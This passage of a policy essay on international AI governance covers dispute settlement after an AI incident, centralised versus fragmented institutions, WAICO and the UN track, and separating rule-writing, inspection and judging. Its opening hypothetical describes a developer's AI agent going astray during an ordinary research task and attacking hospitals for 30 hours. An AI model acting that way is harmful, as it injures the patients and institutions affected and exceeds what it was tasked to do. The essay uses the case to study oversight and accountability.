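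**Joint fact-finding.** A proposes a team of five experts, two from each country and a chair from a third. A asks them to determine which system sent the commands, who gave it the task, and when the developer and B's government found out. They might find an accident like the Medicare breach, an attack by officials or criminals, or a stranger running a copy of the model through rented servers. The team needs access to the logs, a secure place to read them, and B's consent, unless B already gave it in a treaty.

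The experts can protect most of B's secrets by reading only the log entries that contain the hospitals' addresses and date from those 30 hours. They also have to know that nobody has edited the logs. Developers could prepare for this by sending a neutral body a daily "hash" of their logs, a short code computed from the file. If anyone later changed a line, the file would no longer match its hash. The body couldn't read the logs from the hash, but it could use it to confirm that they hadn't been changed.

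If B still refuses, how strongly the refusal suggests guilt depends on how safely B could have cooperated. Suppose A's other evidence puts the probability that B is guilty at 50%, and a guilty state would withhold the logs 90% of the time. Without safeguards, an innocent state might also withhold them 60% of the time to protect its secrets, so the refusal raises the probability of guilt only to 60% (0.45 ÷ 0.75). If a confidential procedure exists, and an innocent state would refuse it only 10% of the time while a guilty state would still refuse 90% of the time, the refusal raises the probability to 90% (0.45 ÷ 0.50). A good confidential procedure is therefore useful even when a state refuses it, because it makes the refusal stronger evidence of guilt.

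**Mediation.** Suppose B does cooperate, and the experts report that the developer's agent went astray during an ordinary research task, without any official's involvement. The two governments now have something to bargain over, but they need a mediator whom both accept and a reason to settle, such as B's wish to keep selling AI services in A. The developer might pay the hospitals, and B might promise faster warnings without admitting liability. In a similar settlement in 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when an American warship shot down an airliner. If B leaves the talks, the mediator cannot force it to return.

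**Arbitration.** A can go to arbitration only if B has agreed to it, in a treaty or for this case. A must also identify a rule that B has broken. The experts found no official involvement, so the arbitrators can't treat the attack as B's own act, and A has to argue that B failed in its duty of due diligence. Suppose the treaty makes that duty binding, and a competent regulator could have cut off the agent four hours after A's warning. B is then responsible only for the last 20 of the 30 hours, or $40 million if the damage was spread evenly. The hospitals would have to recover the other $20 million from the developer.

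If B consented to arbitration in a treaty and then boycotts the hearing, the arbitrators can go ahead without it, as they did in the South China Sea case. A may still wait a long time for its money. Albania did not settle Britain's claim over the mines until the 1990s. If B never consented, no arbitration takes place. A can then publish its evidence, restrict the developer's business at home, or suspend some of its own obligations to B. Suspending obligations is lawful only in response to a breach by B.

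### Whether the facts should come first

In this example, there are good reasons to establish the facts before anyone argues about blame. An accident, a crime and an act of war call for different responses, and A can't sensibly choose a forum until it knows which occurred. Experts can also start within days, while the logs still exist. And a government that would never let judges rule on its conduct may accept a narrower inquiry. After someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent within six weeks. It did not name a culprit, which kept it out of the political argument and made its finding harder to dismiss.

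The same case is also an argument against joint fact-finding. Russia, the main suspect, proposed a joint investigation with Britain. Britain refused to let a suspect help run the inquiry, and the OPCW's executive council rejected the idea by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. A guilty government can use an inquiry to learn what its accuser knows and gain time. In A's case, the experts would also see how the hospitals' defences had failed.

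Facts and law are also hard to separate. Whether B's government "controlled" the developer, or could have foreseen the attack, is partly a legal question, which engineers have no special skill in answering. States also might not use a fact-finding body once they have one. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which dates from 1991 and investigates violations of the laws of war, received its first case only in 2017, although more than 70 states had accepted its authority.

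These objections apply more to open-ended inquiries than to establishing the facts first. A treaty could require the accused state to preserve its logs within a day or two of a complaint and give the experts 60 days to report. The complainant could then go to arbitration even if the accused state had refused to cooperate, and the arbitrators could count that refusal against it. The United States and China would probably reject arbitration, but they might accept the duty to preserve logs because their own hospitals could one day be attacked.

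## One agency or several bodies

If a treaty required governments to preserve logs after an AI incident, someone would have to write the detailed rules, examine the logs and decide whether a government had complied. States could create one organisation for all three tasks or divide them among several. They would also have to decide whether the same people should write and enforce the rules.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) look to older institutions for guidance on how many bodies should govern AI. They call an issue centralised when one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates it, though they treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised because the WTO covers most of it, whereas environmental policy has hundreds of treaties, some of which overlap. AI governance currently resembles environmental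 policy more than trade.

### What states gain and lose by centralising

A single institution can become powerful enough to influence rules made elsewhere. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions for fear of breaking WTO rules. An AI organisation with that much influence could set the terms for other bodies, but it may also discourage useful rules in fields it knows little about.

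Taking part in one institution also requires less money and fewer staff than taking part in many. In November 2026 alone, governments discussed AI in Paris, Shenzhen, Geneva and Bridgetown, and campaign groups and small foreign ministries can't send an expert to every meeting. Each institution also has to hire its own machine learning experts, who are scarce.

But large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. That round also covered services and patents and created the WTO, so the number of parties explains only part of the delay. Cihon and colleagues add that governments find it hardest to agree on a new technology when a few states have most of the stake in it, or when companies know much more about it than governments do, and both are true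 of AI.

If a central institution fails, everybody is affected, as when one WTO member's veto over appointments ended appeals for all the others. Lobbyists also have only one organisation to win over. But splitting the work among several bodies does not reliably prevent capture, because a government or company with plenty of staff can lobby in ten forums at once and its poorer opponents can't. Clauses that expire, or a fixed date for renegotiation, would at least give members a chance to repair a bad design.

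The hardest trade-off is between broad membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change left out most binding duties so that an American president could join without Senate approval. The United States has since left twice, and the remaining members still have the weaker text. A central AI organisation could easily weaken its rules in the same way to gain a member that later leaves.

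Having several institutions, on the other hand, allows forum shopping, in which parties choose the institution most likely to give them the result they want. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from the UN's trade and development body to its patent organisation and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Weaker parties can occasionally do this too. Campaigners against landmines gave up on the forum that now discusses autonomous weapons, which works by consensus, and won a ban elsewhere in 1997. But the United States led most of the successful moves.

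Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body would be valuable, that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation, and that governments should watch the existing bodies before deciding. Their best point is that structure may be the wrong thing to fix if the real problem is rivalry between great powers. The weakness of their advice is that while governments wait, a leading state or company can make its own practice the default.

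### A regime complex or a treaty organisation

Klein and Patrick, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), favour a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single body above them. Their best argument is that different tasks need different members. A scientific panel gains from including every country, whereas some security work may be possible only among a few governments that trust each other. Having separate institutions also means that one blocked negotiation doesn't delay the others. While talks on autonomous weapons made little progress for years, the standards committee SC 42 wrote and published a management standard.

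The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, also prefers agreements on specific subjects to a comprehensive one. It drew on 714 policy documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO. China is not a member of the OECD or NATO, so the documents may make agreement look easier than it is.

Klein and Patrick admit that a regime complex can leave gaps, duplicate work and make it hard to hold governments accountable. It also lets dissatisfied states set up rival bodies. To remedy this, they propose that countries negotiate shared principles from the outset. This is the weakest part of their case, because governments that could agree on such principles would need separate forums much less.

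Huang, in Völkerrechtsblog, takes the opposite view. When rules are only national, developers can move to the most lenient country, companies face conflicting duties, and some harms fall between regulators. Huang would build a single treaty organisation from parts that have worked elsewhere:

- A framework convention would create the organisation, and protocols would follow as members agreed on them.
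- Standing committees of AI safety specialists would draft standards, which the treaty would make enforceable.
- A civil society council would advise the organisation.
- A Frontier Model Evaluation Facility and a compute consortium would each have their own protocol and voting rules but answer to the governing council.

The organisation would also monitor compliance and resolve disputes. Huang's best argument is that a treaty would give the experts' work legal force, whereas a technical body like the ITU can recommend a standard but can't compel anyone to use it. The separate protocols are sensible too, since a state that refused inspections could still join the compute pool. They would also make Huang's single organisation resemble a regime complex with a shared headquarters.

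The plan's main weakness is that states would have to grant these powers. Huang's article appeared eight days after 29 states signed WAICO's treaty, which grants very few of them. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the treaty creates only a Council and a Secretariat. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so it could add expert committees later, but a right to inspect would almost certainly need a new agreement.

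### Overlap in climate and internet governance

Overlapping institutions can work against each other for years. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol listed HFCs among the gases that rich countries had to cut. In 2009 a few governments proposed phasing down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. India and China long resisted, arguing that the gases belonged in the climate talks, and the parties did not agree on an amendment until 2016.

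The result was good, partly because there were two treaties. The Montreal Protocol already had a fund, a respected compliance committee and trade restrictions, so governments could move the problem to the forum with better tools. But having two treaties also delayed action for almost two decades after Kyoto, which would probably be too long for AI governance.

One organisation, ICANN, coordinates the internet's domain names, because if two bodies gave the same name to different owners, users would end up at different sites. Many forums share responsibility for most other internet issues. The UN's Internet Governance Forum discusses these issues, but it has no mandate even to combine the competing sets of principles for governing the internet. Klein and Patrick cite cyberspace as a warning that discord between major powers can fragment governance.

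Parallel UN talks on cyberspace had a more encouraging result. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two groups on how states should behave in cyberspace. The United States wanted a group of 25 experts, and Russia wanted one open to every member. The groups worked on much the same questions at the same time. Yet both adopted reports by consensus in 2021, the reports were largely consistent, and a single forum then took over the work. The United States and Russia sat in both groups, so each could keep wording it found unacceptable out of either report. The United States cannot do the same in WAICO because it has no seat there.

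### The UN track and WAICO so far

Having both a UN track and WAICO has led to some duplicated meetings and hardly any useful competition. It has not led to conflicting rules, because neither side has made any. The UN's Scientific Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, its Global Dialogue does not negotiate, and WAICO's treaty was not yet in force in November 2026.

That could change quickly, because the treaty needs only three ratifications, according to Magliveras. China has ratified it and Russia's government has accepted it, so one more state might be enough. In an organisation of three members, two would make a quorum and could take decisions together.

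The duplication is modest. The Global Dialogue met in Geneva about two weeks before the Shanghai conference that launched WAICO. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes WAICO as running alongside the UN track, not within it. WAICO is nominally meant to cooperate with the UN. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists promoting "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework" among WAICO's functions and support for the UN among its three priorities. Xinhua reported that UN Secretary-General Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative. None of this obliges either side to consult the other before adopting a text.

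Experts disagree about what WAICO is for. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 expects it to make China's approach to AI seem normal to its members, who can then promote that approach in more influential forums. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks it mostly brings together projects that China was already running with individual countries, and that Chinese norms may spread more through models and infrastructure than through documents. Caster's view fits the trend described in *China’s Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), with Beijing moving from infrastructure and technical standards towards reshaping norms and institutions.

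Blablová also expects WAICO to give China a standing group of supporters at the UN. WAICO's 38 founding members are about a fifth of the UN's 193 members. If every UN member voted, they could supply nearly two fifths of the 97 votes needed for a simple majority.

Competition would be useful if it led each side to offer more. China has promised training places and a weather warning system, while the fund that Guterres proposed still has no named donors, so China has offered more so far. Neither side offers inspections of frontier developers, and neither covers military AI, because WAICO's treaty and the UN Panel's mandate apply only to civilian uses.

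### Whether one body should write rules, inspect and judge

Inspectors who wrote a rule may be slow to report that it doesn't work. If they also judge the cases they bring, they have little reason to doubt their own accusations. Governments that both make rules and judge breaches can change a rule to protect an ally.

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the best-known case of conflicting roles. From 1954 it had to promote nuclear power and also protect the public from it. In 1972 and 1973 it held hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown, and some of its own researchers testified that they doubted its rules. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving research and promotion to one new agency and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

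Congress separated only promotion from regulation, so this case is not an argument for separating every function. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still writes rules, inspects reactors and holds hearings. It keeps its hearing judges apart from its inspectors, and the losing side can appeal to a federal court. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the regulator despite the split.

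WAICO's treaty combines the roles that Congress separated. WAICO's functions include matching AI suppliers with buyers and coordinating governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras adds that WAICO can take money from companies if the Council approves and the money does not distort its work. If WAICO helped arrange sales of a developer's model and also accepted a donation from that developer, few outsiders would trust a safety standard it wrote for the model.

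The IAEA promotes nuclear technology, inspects nuclear facilities and, through its Board, finds states in non-compliance, although separate departments handle assistance and safeguards. Combining these roles gives inspectors colleagues who know how reactors work and lets the Board use the agency's aid as leverage. In 2007 the Board suspended 22 of the agency's 55 aid projects in Iran, after the Security Council restricted such assistance. Iran went on enriching uranium, so this pressure was too weak to change a policy the government valued more than the aid.

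Institutions can also link financial help to compliance without merging. Some of the money for closing Russia's CFC factories came through a separate fund, the Global Environment Facility, which consulted the Montreal Protocol's compliance committee before paying.

Shared expertise is a better reason for combining tasks. ICAO writes aviation standards and also audits states against them, so its auditors can tell the people drafting the next version which requirements states fail to meet. AI has fewer experts than aviation and changes much faster, so having separate groups write and run tests could leave both short of staff. The case for combining tasks is weaker when one of them is judging disputes. The ICAO Council acts as a court, and critics have complained that its members are governments, not independent judges.

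A separate judge can reduce the number of honest states wrongly found in breach. Suppose inspectors visit 50 states, 10 of which are cheating, and accuse 9 of the cheats and 4 of the 40 honest states. If the inspectors have the last word, 4 of the 13 states found in breach are innocent. Now suppose an independent panel reviews the accusations and rejects 3 of the 4 wrong ones, but also 1 of the 9 right ones. It finds 9 states in breach, only 1 of which is innocent, but 2 cheats escape instead of 1. Where the danger is catastrophic, a treaty could reduce this drawback by letting inspectors order a short halt while the panel decides.

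Several AI governance proposals do not sufficiently separate judging compliance from an institution's other work. *Article III* of MIRI's draft treaty would have one conference of all members both revise the technical annexes and consider compliance cases. A state under investigation could lobby to raise the threshold it had crossed, so the treaty should specify that the old threshold still applies to its case. Bayer would have one organisation license the interfaces through which customers reach high-risk models and cut off those that broke its principles. This would be fast, and Bayer includes a right of appeal but names no separate body to hear appeals. Under Huang's plan, the evaluation facility would answer to the council of the organisation that sets the standards.

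On this evidence, one body can write AI tests and carry out inspections, provided that others promote the technology and judge disputes.

### Arrangements that join separate bodies

Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the others' test results. If ten countries each tested the same eight new models in a year, they would run 80 evaluations, but with full recognition they would need only eight. Governments already recognize one another's security certificates for computer products under the Common Criteria arrangement, but since 2014 members have mostly had to accept only certificates for fairly basic checks. Governments would probably be just as cautious about tests of whether a model can help make a weapon.

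Shared terms are easier to agree on. In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency developed a scale that ranks nuclear events from 1 to 7, so that officials and the public can quickly understand a report from another country. The World Internet Conference proposes it as a model for classifying AI risks. A scale for AI incidents would also help the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, because the two governments could agree to report every incident at level 3 or above.

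Observers can follow a body's work without voting on it. According to SESEC, WAICO's Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. The UN and the United States could each ask for a seat, though the Council would decide whether to admit them. The United States might prefer seeing drafts as they develop to hearing about them afterwards.

Referral clauses pass a case from one institution to another, as when the IAEA reports a state to the Security Council, but they don't make the second institution act. A stronger version obliges one body to accept another's findings of fact. The WTO's main agreement on goods requires members to accept the IMF's findings on a country's currency reserves. In the late 1990s, India defended its import restrictions by saying its reserves were too low. The WTO panel consulted the IMF, which considered the reserves adequate,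 and India lost. Arbitrators in an AI dispute could similarly rely on technical inspectors, so they wouldn't have to examine a model themselves.

Treaties can also require institutions to respect one another. For example, the agreement on biodiversity in the high seas must not "undermine" existing bodies, as the United Nations' *Arrangements to enhance cooperation with relevant legal instruments and frameworks* (2025) explains. Such a clause prevents open conflict, but an inactive organisation could use it to keep others out of its field.

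The UN's agreements with independent organisations are a more practical tool. A UN survey of these agreements covers clauses on attending each other's meetings, proposing agenda items, exchanging documents and assisting the Security Council. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, has asked for work on such an agreement for a new advisory centre. WAICO could seek one once its treaty is in force. A duty to exchange drafts would do more to prevent conflicting rules than a general promise to converge.

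### One possible division of labour

Existing institutions could do most of the work if governments connected them.

| Task | Who would do it | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the evidence on AI risks | UN Scientific Panel | Access to developers' unpublished test results |
| Agree on terms and a scale for incidents | UN Global Dialogue, with SC 42 writing the definitions | A mandate for the Dialogue to agree on a text |
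| Develop test methods | The network of government AI institutes, with SC 42 adopting the methods that work | A way for Chinese laboratories to join the trials |
| Warn other countries | National agencies, through the US-China channel and similar ones | Laws that make companies report, and a route to third countries |
| Inspect frontier developers | A small independent inspectorate | The inspectorate itself, and any right of entry |
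| Help poorer states | WAICO and the proposed UN fund | Donors for the fund, and a joint list of who is helping whom |
| Settle disputes | Independent fact-finders and arbitrators | Governments' consent |

The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague could provide staff and rules for the fact-finders and arbitrators. It already administers cases between states, and the United States, China and Russia are all members. WAICO would have no part in approving models, so its work promoting AI would not conflict with a duty to regulate it. The inspectors could help the institutes and SC 42 improve the tests but would not decide whether a government had broken the treaty.

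The lack of an inspectorate weakens most of the other arrangements. The Scientific Panel has to depend on what companies publish, and arbitrators have no trusted findings to rely on. The United States and China are unlikely to admit outside inspectors soon, so an inspectorate could start by checking the reports of national regulators, as ICAO's auditors do with aviation authorities, and examine a developer directly only when the developer's government agrees.

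The incident scale could come first because it needs no treaty and reveals no company's secrets, and the two governments have to define a reportable incident anyway before their channel can work. If they published the definition, SC 42 could adopt it, and countries such as Australia could write it into their reporting laws.
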